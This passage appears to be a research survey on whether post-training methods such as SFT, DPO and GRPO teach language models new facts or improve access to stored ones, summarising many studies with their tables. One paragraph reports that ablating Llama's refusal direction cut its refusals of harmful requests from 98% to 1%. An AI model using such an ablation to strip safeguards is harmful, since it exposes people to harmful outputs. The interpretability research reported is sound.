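Each item had 15 pieces of real code. For each piece, DeepSeek-V3 wrote two versions of the call, one for the old library and one for the new. Ten pairs per item were used for training and five for testing. SFT trained models on the new call alone. DPO used the new call as the chosen answer and the old one as the rejected answer. Two related preference methods, ORPO and SimPO, used the same pairs.

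In the main test, a model had to complete the arguments of a call in unfamiliar code. BLEU measured the overlap between its completion and the correct new call.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 18.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.9 | 18.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.4 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 26.8 |

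DPO scored higher than SFT on three models and lower on two. Both methods trained on text containing the new call, so the results fit the view that DPO teaches facts largely through its chosen answers. They also show that a model can still learn the new call when the old one is added as a rejected answer.

BLEU only roughly measures whether a model has learned the new fact. The old and new calls often share most of their arguments, so a model can raise its score by learning to write a complete argument list without learning what changed. On multiple-choice questions with four possible calls, where guessing would score 25%, Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 28.5% to 33.4% after DPO. It scored 33.7% with SFT. A model that knew the new interface should have done much better.

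In a separate experiment on 32 of the interfaces, ten examples per interface worked better than five, but going up to 50 added little. Repeated examples seem to help a model complete calls in familiar patterns before they give it reliable knowledge of the new interface.

### Putting the correct answer into the group

In GRPO the model writes all the answers, so there is normally no chosen text from which it could learn a missing fact. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) changes this by adding the correct answer to each group. Its method, GRIN, first uses SFT on simple questions and answers that the model has extracted from a set of documents. The model then writes more varied questions and answers with each document in its prompt. In the last stage, the model answers each of those varied questions eight times without the document, and GRIN adds the answer it wrote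 earlier to the group.

Let A be an answer's advantage, here not divided by the group's standard deviation. For its own eight attempts, the model follows the usual GRPO update. For the inserted answer y, the objective adds

A(y) log q(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the current model gives to that answer. Its gradient is A(y) ∇ log q(y), which is the SFT gradient on the correct answer multiplied by its advantage.

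Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If k of the eight attempts are correct, the group's mean reward is (k + 1)/9, and the inserted answer has an advantage of (8 − k)/9. This is 8/9 when every attempt fails, 4/9 when half succeed and 0 when all do. The model therefore imitates the inserted answer strongly at first and stops once it can answer reliably without it.

When all eight attempts fail, each has an advantage of −1/9. Equal downward pushes on a model's own samples cancel on average, as in Pan and colleagues' version of DPO. Only the push towards the inserted text remains, so the update is, on average, SFT. The model learns the fact by imitation, and reinforcement takes over only when some of its own answers succeed.

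Hou and colleagues compare this with LUFFY, a method that also mixes outside answers into GRPO but multiplies their gradient by a probability ratio. If the model gives a token in an unfamiliar name a probability of 0.001 and the model that wrote the answer gave it 0.5, the ratio is 0.002. The gradient for that token is then 500 times smaller than in SFT with the same advantage. This correction makes sense when a model already knows how to produce an answer, but it almost stops the model from learning a new name or date.

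They tested the methods on Qwen3-4B with two new benchmarks. BLANK contains 776 documents, some published after the model's training cutoff and others on which it had failed every question from an existing dataset. COUNTER contains 252 articles that contradict the model's existing knowledge. The researchers had the model write each article as an encyclopedia entry, then had Gemini replace the names, dates and places with consistent false ones. The questions in both benchmarks test single facts, several facts at once, and conclusions that combine facts, such as someone's age when they took a job.

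In the table, the rows for GRPO, SFT, LUFFY and GRIN differ only in the last stage of training. Self-Tuning is a separate method based on SFT with varied, self-generated material.

| Method | BLANK, single fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | BLANK, average | COUNTER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 14.2% |
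| SFT | 27.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| LUFFY | 35.2% | 9.6% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 35.1% | 43.7% |
| No training, document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 49.3% | 57.5% |

On BLANK, plain GRPO did not teach the missing facts, as the argument about zero advantages predicts. But it also scored below the untrained model, even though the first stage had already used SFT on the facts. On COUNTER, it scored above the untrained model, which the first-stage SFT could explain. The results do not include a score after the first stage, so on BLANK, GRPO may have undone some of what the model learned from SFT, or SFT may have taught it little.

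A complete lack of training signal can't explain a decline on BLANK, because zero advantages would have left the model roughly unchanged. The reward also included up to half a point for overlapping words and half a point for the right format, so wrong answers could receive different scores. Training may therefore have reinforced the wording of a good answer without its facts.

On BLANK, where the model lacks the facts, Self-Tuning recalled single facts slightly better than GRIN, so imitation alone can teach missing facts about as well as GRIN can. On COUNTER, where the new facts contradict old beliefs, GRIN recalled 54.6% of single facts and Self-Tuning 35.1%. GRIN did better on both benchmarks when a question required several facts or an inference. The SFT baseline used the same training questions and answers as GRIN, so the difference is hard to attribute to better data. Reinforcing the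 model's own successful answers seems to have helped it use what it had learned. The advantage was smaller with Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 30.5% on COUNTER with GRIN and 27.2% with Self-Tuning.

COUNTER also separates learning a new fact from no longer stating an old one. The researchers sampled five answers to each single-fact question and counted how often at least one stated the old belief. The share was 89.9% before training, 39.6% after SFT, 24.9% after plain GRPO and 24.1% after GRIN. The two forms of reward training thus suppressed the old answers about equally well, but the model gave the new fact only 23.0% of the time after plain GRPO, compared with 54.6% after GRIN, which also trained it to imitate the correct text.

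*Typhoon-S* (2026) similarly adds a next-token loss to GRPO to teach knowledge that the model lacks. This loss lets the model learn from text it did not write, so a gain from the combined training would not show that the knowledge came from the rewards.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the different ways a model might learn a fact while holding the facts and the amount of training constant. PASTA and style-debiased DPO use continued pretraining before preference training, and GRIN uses SFT before GRPO. KDPO has no such earlier stage and is compared directly with ordinary DPO, but its test seems to reveal part of the answer. The pairs in CodeSync contain real interfaces, some of which may already have been in a model's training data.

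A cleaner experiment would start with a released instruct model and invent several thousand people with random birth dates, as in the biographies experiment. No document about them would appear in any earlier training. The researchers would then train separate copies of the model in four ways:

- SFT on answers that state the correct dates.
- DPO with the correct date in the chosen answer and a false date in the rejected one.
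- DPO on pairs of answers that the model wrote itself, ranked with an answer key.
- GRPO on the model's own answers, scored with the same key.

All copies would need to train on each person the same number of times, and each method would need a suitable learning rate, since the rates in these studies differ by a factor of 100. The test would use new wordings and have the model write its whole answer unaided. With 67,200 possible dates, even 1% accuracy would be far above chance. Probes trained on data about other people could test for dates that the model had stored but could not state.

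If only the first two copies learned the dates, they would probably have learned them from the correct text. If DPO on outside answers did much worse than SFT, the preference loss itself would be hindering learning. If the last two copies learned a substantial number of dates, the model would have learned facts from choices and scores alone, and the researchers could check its samples to see how it had found the right dates.

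Researchers could also continue pretraining other copies of the model on biographies of half the people, then give those copies the same preference training on the other half. If preference training improved recall of the first half, that would show improved access to stored facts, because the preference data would never mention those people. The experiment would take modest compute for a model of this size. All seven rounds of PASTA's training took about nine hours on a single GPU.

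## Where facts sit in a model before and after post-training

Nobody has yet run that cleaner experiment, but released models provide other evidence. Developers often publish both a base model and the instruct model they made from it, so researchers can see what full-scale post-training did to facts the base model already had. Some have compared the two models' internal processing and others their answers, and these comparisons give rather different impressions.

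### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the parts of a network that matter when it recalls a fact. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces one hidden state per token. The method runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the hidden states.
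2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the model's input. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the model needed. Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a map. Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, scores each restored state by the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

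recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.5, that would recover 54% of the lost probability.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect came mostly from feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, rather than attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks work like a lookup table, retrieving what the model has learned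 about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the map from causal tracing shows where facts are stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. If the map showed which weights held a fact, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing found the largest effects. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Causal tracing shows where information about the answer is present while the model processes a prompt, but editing other weights can also change the answer and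 might even work better.

### Base and post-trained maps

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied a variant of the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each family, they compared the base model with the official instruct model and a version post-trained with SFT only. They used pairs of statements instead of noise. Each pair had a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and a true one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The model read four labelled examples and then judged the false statement, while the researchers replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding state from the true statement. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the state from the true statement carried relevant information.

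They repeated this for seven sets of statements about cities, Spanish words, the sizes of numbers, and facts from the SFT data, and averaged the results for each set into one map per model. The table gives the correlations between the base and post-trained maps. The last column gives the largest difference at any one position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison with the base model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Largest difference |
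|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruct | 0.9805 | 0.9978 | 0.5 |
| Llama, SFT only | 0.9792 | 0.9978 | 0.5 |
| Mistral, instruct | 0.9838 | 0.9985 | 0.4 |
| Mistral, SFT only (without one outlier) | 0.9675 | 0.9974 | 0.5 |

The outlier was a correlation of −0.08 on negated statements about Spanish words, where there were only 15 pairs. The Mistral SFT model did so poorly on this task that it mostly answered "TRUE" to false statements anyway, so replacing almost any state appeared to work.

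Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where a model stores knowledge. Their maps of where knowledge is stored are alike, but the correlations overstate the similarity because the researchers first set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removed the weaker differences. A difference of 0.5 at one position is also substantial, since it is half the full scale.

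Identical maps would still be weak evidence of whether a model had learned anything new. ROME can make a model output Paris as the Space Needle's location by changing one layer, and a trace of the edited model would presumably still peak at the end of the building's name, even though the model now outputs a different city. If post-training taught the model about a city it had never encountered, the model would probably process that city at the same tokens and layers as every other city. Each map is also an average over as many as 487 pairs, so a few new facts would barely affect it.

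The statements were also easy. Du and colleagues included a set from the SFT data to cover what post-training had taught, but even that set consists of facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, which appear many times in the pretraining data of any base model of this size. Two of the seven sets consist of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, which hardly count as stored facts.

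In a second experiment, Du and colleagues moved hidden states between the base and post-trained models instead of within one model. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, so post-training preserved the model's ability to use the old representations. States from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that post-training also develops new knowledge representations, but a new representation doesn't have to contain a new fact. The post-trained model may encode the same fact about Paris in a form that the base model can't use.

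### Truth, refusal and confidence

The same study looked at three things that affect what a model states, including truthfulness. Du and colleagues subtracted a model's average hidden state on false statements from its average on true ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. A probe built from the Llama base model classified the instruct model's hidden states about as accurately as the instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points on six test sets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's hidden states also flipped its "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as adding the instruct model's own direction.

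Post-training evidently built much of the model's mechanism for refusing requests, while leaving its internal signal for true and false largely as it was. The Llama instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction from its hidden states, it refused 1%, but when they instead removed the refusal direction they had found in the base model, it still refused 95%. Adding the base model's direction caused refusals on only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the instruct model's own direction.

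"Entropy neurons" make a model more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. The base and post-trained models examined had mostly the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence.

These results are consistent with post-training changing how a model answers while leaving its facts intact. However, all the knowledge tests measured whether the model could recognize a true statement, not whether it could recall a fact unaided.

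### A base model that recalls more

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested open recall in a competition for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The model had to list every correct answer for a pair such as (Albert Einstein, city of death), without documents or fine-tuning. The correct response was an empty list for nearly a fifth of the pairs, including (Barack Obama, city of death). The final score, between 0 and 1, averages how complete and how accurate the lists are.

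Khalil and Mourad gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model a few completed lines followed by an unfinished one, such as "The total area of Vygozero is", sampled 64 to 256 continuations and kept the answers that recurred. The base model scored 0.6836 this way, while the instruct version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. The instruct version did worse on all six relations, with the largest gap on areas (0.617 against 0.820) and the smallest on countries' neighbours (0.946 against 0.958).

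Besides having different weights from the completion system, the chat system had its own prompts, checking questions and rules for choosing answers, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system unchanged on the base and instruct versions of four models. With only the weights changed, the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.085 lower than the base version, about three quarters of the original gap. The drop was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

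A smaller test on 100 questions about areas compared the prompt formats directly. Khalil and Mourad sampled each model 8 to 12 times per question and counted its most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The last two columns give the share of questions for which at least one sample was right.

| Model | Base, completion | Instruct, chat | Instruct, completion | Any sample right, base | Any sample right, instruct in chat |
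|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

The instruct models did about equally well in both formats, so the chat format can't explain the gap. Each figure is for the best of several wordings, chosen on the same 100 questions, so all the figures are slightly too high.

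About ten samples can't distinguish a deleted fact from an unlikely one, so the evidence doesn't establish Khalil and Mourad's claim that the tuned Gemma 3 model forgot facts it had learned. If post-training lowers the probability of a correct figure from 30% to 3%, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten samples falls from 97% to 26%, even though the fact is still in the weights. The results do show that post-training can make a large share of a model's facts much less accessible, but it doesn't always do so, since Gemma 2 27B lost nothing in the full system. All four models are finished instruct models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether SFT, preference optimization or reinforcement learning caused the loss.

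### Test scores from stage to stage

An older and better-known comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), found almost no change in exam scores after RLHF. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially altered the base model's capability.

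Some individual exam scores changed much more than the average. The score in AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and in AP Chemistry it rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But these exams are short, and the drop in microeconomics is four questions out of 30. The three sommelier theory exams are probably the closest to a plain test of facts. GPT-4 gained 1.7, 3.0 and 2.3 points on them after RLHF, or between five and nine questions each. Chance could easily produce gains of that size.

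RLHF changed how GPT-4 expressed its knowledge. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects popular misconceptions, improved greatly after RLHF, although OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained the test's questions. Both changes can happen without a model gaining or losing any facts.

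The GPT-4 comparison covers post-training as a single step. Open models can be compared stage by stage, because their developers publish scores, and often weights, after each stage. The table shows the Olmo 3 reasoning models alongside results from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe applied to Llama 3.1. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

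| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | |
| Olmo 3 32B, MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, MMLU | not given | 68.7 | 68.2 | |
| Tulu 3 70B, MMLU | not given | 83.3 | 83.1 | |
| Olmo 3 7B, PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | |
| Olmo 3 32B, PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO barely changed MMLU scores but raised PopQA scores by 3.9 points in both Olmo models. MMLU includes the correct answer among the options, while PopQA requires the model to produce a name itself. A change in access to facts or in style of answering should therefore show up mainly in PopQA.

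Answer style may account for some of the change in PopQA scores. Ettinger and colleagues list the scoring rule as "EM recall", which presumably gives credit if the correct name appears anywhere in the answer. A wordier answer that mentions several names could then score higher even if the model knows nothing new. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat replies, the 32-billion-parameter model's score also peaked after DPO and fell with more reinforcement learning.

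The reinforcement learning stage could have changed the model substantially. It used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studied the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. Even so, the knowledge scores moved by only a few points, and in different directions. Longer training of the larger model raised MMLU by one point and lowered PopQA by one. Widespread deletion of facts should have lowered both scores, although better reasoning could have offset the loss on MMLU.

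To find out whether the PopQA gain after DPO includes any new facts, researchers would have to search the training data for the answers to questions the model got wrong before DPO and right afterward.

### Following documents through post-training

Benchmark scores don't show when a model first encountered a fact. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues controlled this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) by making two versions of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller model in the Olmo series. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the model's official midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. The developer's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from those replacements, served as the control.

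For their main results, Banaei and colleagues used 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that neither model had previously trained on. They inserted one document from each pair once into the treated model's training data. For each inserted document, they measured how much more likely its text was under the treated model than under the control, then subtracted the same figure for its partner, which neither model trained on. The subtraction matters because the treated model also became better at arXiv papers in general. This general improvement was larger for papers not in its training data than the effect of inclusion was for the inserted papers.

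A single exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, making each token about 2% more likely. Banaei and colleagues then post-trained both models with the same data, order and random seeds. They used the recipe from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which consists of SFT on several hundred thousand prompts, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

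| After | Average trace (nats per token) | Share remaining | Average divided by spread across pairs | Correlation with each pair's original trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 | |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| RL | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The figure rose from 70% to 90% during DPO, even though both models trained on the same preference pairs. Those pairs can't have supplied the difference between the models, so SFT must have left that information in the weights while reducing its effect on the model's predictions.

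But the recovery was only partial. The spread across pairs grew faster than the average, so the trace became harder to distinguish from noise at every stage. The correlations in the last column also fell, so the documents with the strongest traces after post-training were often not those with the strongest traces before. The average may have persisted because some documents' traces grew while others shrank.

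Midtraining was much more destructive than post-training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates of midtraining had kept at most 21% of their peak trace by the end of that stage, about 20,000 updates later. The entire post-training recipe removed only about a tenth of what remained. This isn't surprising, since midtraining involves far more text, but it means a model probably doesn't lose most of its facts in post-training.

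A model can have this kind of trace without having learned a fact. Banaei and colleagues measured the probability of raw text and did not ask the models any questions. A paper can become more likely because the model has learned its vocabulary and phrasing, and a 2% gain per token after one reading is far too small for the model to recall a birth date. Repetition produces a much stronger trace. Papers inserted 32 times gained 0.73 nats per token, roughly doubling each token's probability.

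### Storage and access

The exposure study makes forgetting a less plausible explanation for the instruction tax. Gemma 3 12B lost about half of its correct answers to questions about areas, whereas the full OLMo 2 recipe removed about a tenth of the average trace that documents had left in the weights. The comparison is loose, because the models differ greatly in size and Google's recipe for Gemma 3 may be harsher than the one for OLMo 2. Loss of access to stored facts is still the better explanation for most of the tax, particularly as Gemma 2 27B went through instruction training without a similar drop.

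*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one model. After SFT on a specialist domain, the model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, which uses open-ended trivia questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and a medical test, held steady or rose slightly. The paper interprets this as a failure to express facts that the model still has. That is probably right, though the tests cover different facts. A stricter comparison would use the same TriviaQA questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form.

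These comparisons don't rule out that post-training adds facts, because a model could learn several thousand new facts on top of the many it already had while its MMLU score and map stayed stable. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports evidence that models do store new facts, though false ones. It used multiple-choice questions to test whether post-training had made models more inclined to choose false facts they had earlier made up, and found an average "memorization score" of 4.83 points. The effect is small, but it means that the set of associations in the weights does not stay fixed after pretraining.

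Banaei and colleagues plan to release their models, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers could write questions about the papers that the treated model was trained on up to 32 times, then test both it and the control after midtraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The control's score would indicate how many answers a model can guess. If the treated model's advantage grew during post-training, the gain would have to come from better access to facts it had already learned, because both models had the same post-training data.

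## How reinforcement learning improves recall of stored facts

Better access can explain a gain in accuracy only if the model had stored facts that it was failing to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much of this hidden knowledge three instruct models have. They collected many candidate answers to each question, gave every candidate a score S, and counted how often a correct candidate c outscored a wrong candidate w:

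K = (number of pairs with S(c) > S(w)) / (number of pairs)

Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden states as it reads the question and the answer.

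The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, the candidates were about 1,000 answers sampled from the model, plus the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

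One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave 76% of its probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and almost none to "Volvo Buses". The probe nevertheless scored both correct candidates above all four wrong ones. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though all the model's own samples were wrong.

A probe can learn to detect something other than truth, but learning to detect probable answers would have worked against this result. The probe's correct training examples were the model's most probable answers, and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. If it had learned only to tell these apart by probability, it would have ranked a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

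Larger models also fail to recall some facts they have stored, especially obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Training could therefore improve recall substantially without adding facts.

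### Rewarding short answers

*Beyond Reasoning* tested whether rewards can bring out such facts. It trained instruct models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with GRPO on closed-book questions and told them to reply with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each reply with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Each trained model answered every training question five times in each of eight passes over the data.

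To keep training facts out of the test, *Beyond Reasoning* searched for test questions that resembled training questions and used a language model to check whether each pair asked for the same fact. Removing the matches reduced the test set for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, from 3,610 to 3,300 questions.

The experiment also included three other training methods. SFT trained the model to imitate the reference answers. DPO used the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled answers from the current model, kept one correct answer per question and trained the model to imitate it.

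| Training | Natural Questions, Llama 8B | Natural Questions, OLMo 7B | Natural Questions, Qwen 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 8B | PopQA, Llama 8B | SimpleQA, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15% | 22.79% | 21.42% | 63.54% | 23.52% | 5.43% |
| SFT | 29.45% | 25.39% | 23.67% | 62.35% | 29.52% | 5.43% |
| DPO | 30.48% | 23.06% | 22.94% | 64.40% | 24.49% | 5.11% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70% | 25.33% | 27.03% | 65.21% | 27.75% | 5.52% |
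| GRPO | 46.39% | 36.91% | 34.12% | 69.89% | 31.44% | 4.74% |

GRPO gave the largest gains on every dataset except SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions. The gains also appeared with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on Natural Questions rose from 34.64% to 49.61%. Models trained on one dataset improved on the others, again except on SimpleQA.

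Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers barely helped the original models, so reinforcement learning must have done more than make each model give its most common answer more often. It changed which answer was most common on many questions, even though those questions were not in the training data.

The DPO result is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy hardly changed even on the training questions, so DPO may have altered the model too little. The pairs also included reference answers written by people, so the result doesn't show what DPO would do with fresh pairs of the model's own answers.

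Some of GRPO's gain probably came from the models learning to phrase correct answers more clearly, in ways the Qwen judge would recognize. In a check of 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after, the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it did reject some that people accepted. The judge marked 45 of the earlier outputs and 59 of the later ones correct, whereas people marked 56 and 64. By the human count, the gain was 8 points instead of 14, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate.

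### The value of nearly impossible questions

*Beyond Reasoning* sampled 128 answers to each test question before training to measure how often the model already gave the correct one. Among the questions that the model had got wrong with greedy decoding before training, reinforcement learning fixed the greedy answer about 52% of the time if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% of the time if it had appeared in at least 65. It also fixed between 6% and 13% of the questions for which the correct answer had never appeared in the samples.

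The pass@k results were similar. One or two samples from a trained model were about as likely to include the correct answer as 16 or 32 samples from the original. The gap narrowed as k increased to 256, because the original model could usually find the same answers with enough attempts. Yang reports a comparable result in physics, where nine of ten apparently new solution steps in a random sample also appeared in the starting model's attempts.

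The most surprising result concerns the training questions. *Beyond Reasoning* divided them by how often the original model had answered correctly, then trained separate models on equally large subsets. It measured the share of the full gain that each subset recovered:

(accuracy after training on the subset − accuracy before) / (accuracy after training on all data − accuracy before)

Training only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples recovered 83% of the gain, although these questions made up only about 18% of the data. Training only on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, and training only on those with at least 65 recovered 31%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate training run, and the model evidently learns much the same thing from each subset.

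An answer that never appears in 128 samples may still be likely enough to appear during training. If its probability is 1%, it has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples, and a 33% chance of appearing at least once among the 40 answers the model writes to that question during training. When it does appear, the update is large, because *Beyond Reasoning* divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives a single correct answer among five an advantage of about 2. If four of the five are correct, each correct answer gets only about 0.5. If all five are correct, every advantage is zero, so easy questions soon stop contributing to training.

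This explains how the model learns from hard questions, but not why it does better on other questions. A plausible reason is that a reward on a hard question favours an answer the model had ranked low, while a reward on an easy question confirms its first choice. Over thousands of hard questions, training could strengthen whatever internal signal distinguishes a correct answer that the model ranks low from a wrong one that it ranks first. Gekhman and colleagues' probes show that such a signal exists, but nobody has shown that reinforcement learning uses it.

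The choice of reward also mattered. Llama reached 46.39% on Natural Questions with the Qwen judge, but only 32.12% with a reward for exact matches with the reference text. *Beyond Reasoning* attributes the difference to rewards being too rare. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model learned so much from the questions with no correct samples, where rewards must have been at least as rare. Exact matching also gives correct answers in other wordings the same reward as false ones, so it may have pushed the model away from many true answers.

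### Learning to recall from facts the model lacks

In *Beyond Reasoning*, the training questions covered the same kinds of facts as the test questions. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated the two sets more strictly in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 731 questions that it had failed three times and whose count was zero, and tested it on 208 questions that it had also failed three times but whose count was above 100.

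The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions covered other relations, mainly composers, parents and capitals. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 21 of the 208 test questions correctly (10.1%). After SFT on the same training questions, it answered 2 correctly (0.96%). A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 7.05% after reinforcement learning and 0.64% after SFT.

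The starting accuracy was 0% because Zhang and colleagues had kept only questions the model failed. The model could therefore get some right on a retest by luck, but the SFT result suggests this effect was small. Qwen3 wasn't trained on Dolma, so the counts are only a rough guide to what was in its training data. Still, it's hard to see how rare facts about film directors could have taught the model the names of composers. The training must have changed something more general, such as how the model retrieves stored facts or how readily it gives a name.

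Zhang and colleagues interpret the change as the model getting better at navigating the knowledge it has stored. They tested this by comparing eight pairs of released instruct and reasoning models on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about medical codes. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. They then asked both models to recall the category and structure of each code before choosing. DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 to 79.2%, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt contained no medical facts, so DeepSeek-V3 must already have stored much of what it needed.

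This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models in a pair may differ in other parts of their training. Reasoning models also generate reasoning before answering a direct question, while instruct models mostly don't. One effect of the structured prompt is therefore to give the instruct models more text in which to reason.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much post-training changed a model's hidden states at the end of 100 questions and 100 matching statements. One pair was a question asking what medical code 87.15 means and a sentence giving its meaning, a contrast X-ray of the sinus. The states changed less for statements than for questions. The researchers conclude that post-training changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts intact. But the difference was small in the Qwen2.5 instruct model, where the average similarity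 to the base model was 0.976 for statements and 0.966 for questions. A statement also contains the answer, so the hidden state at its end reveals little about whether the model could have recalled that answer.

### Why fresh samples matter

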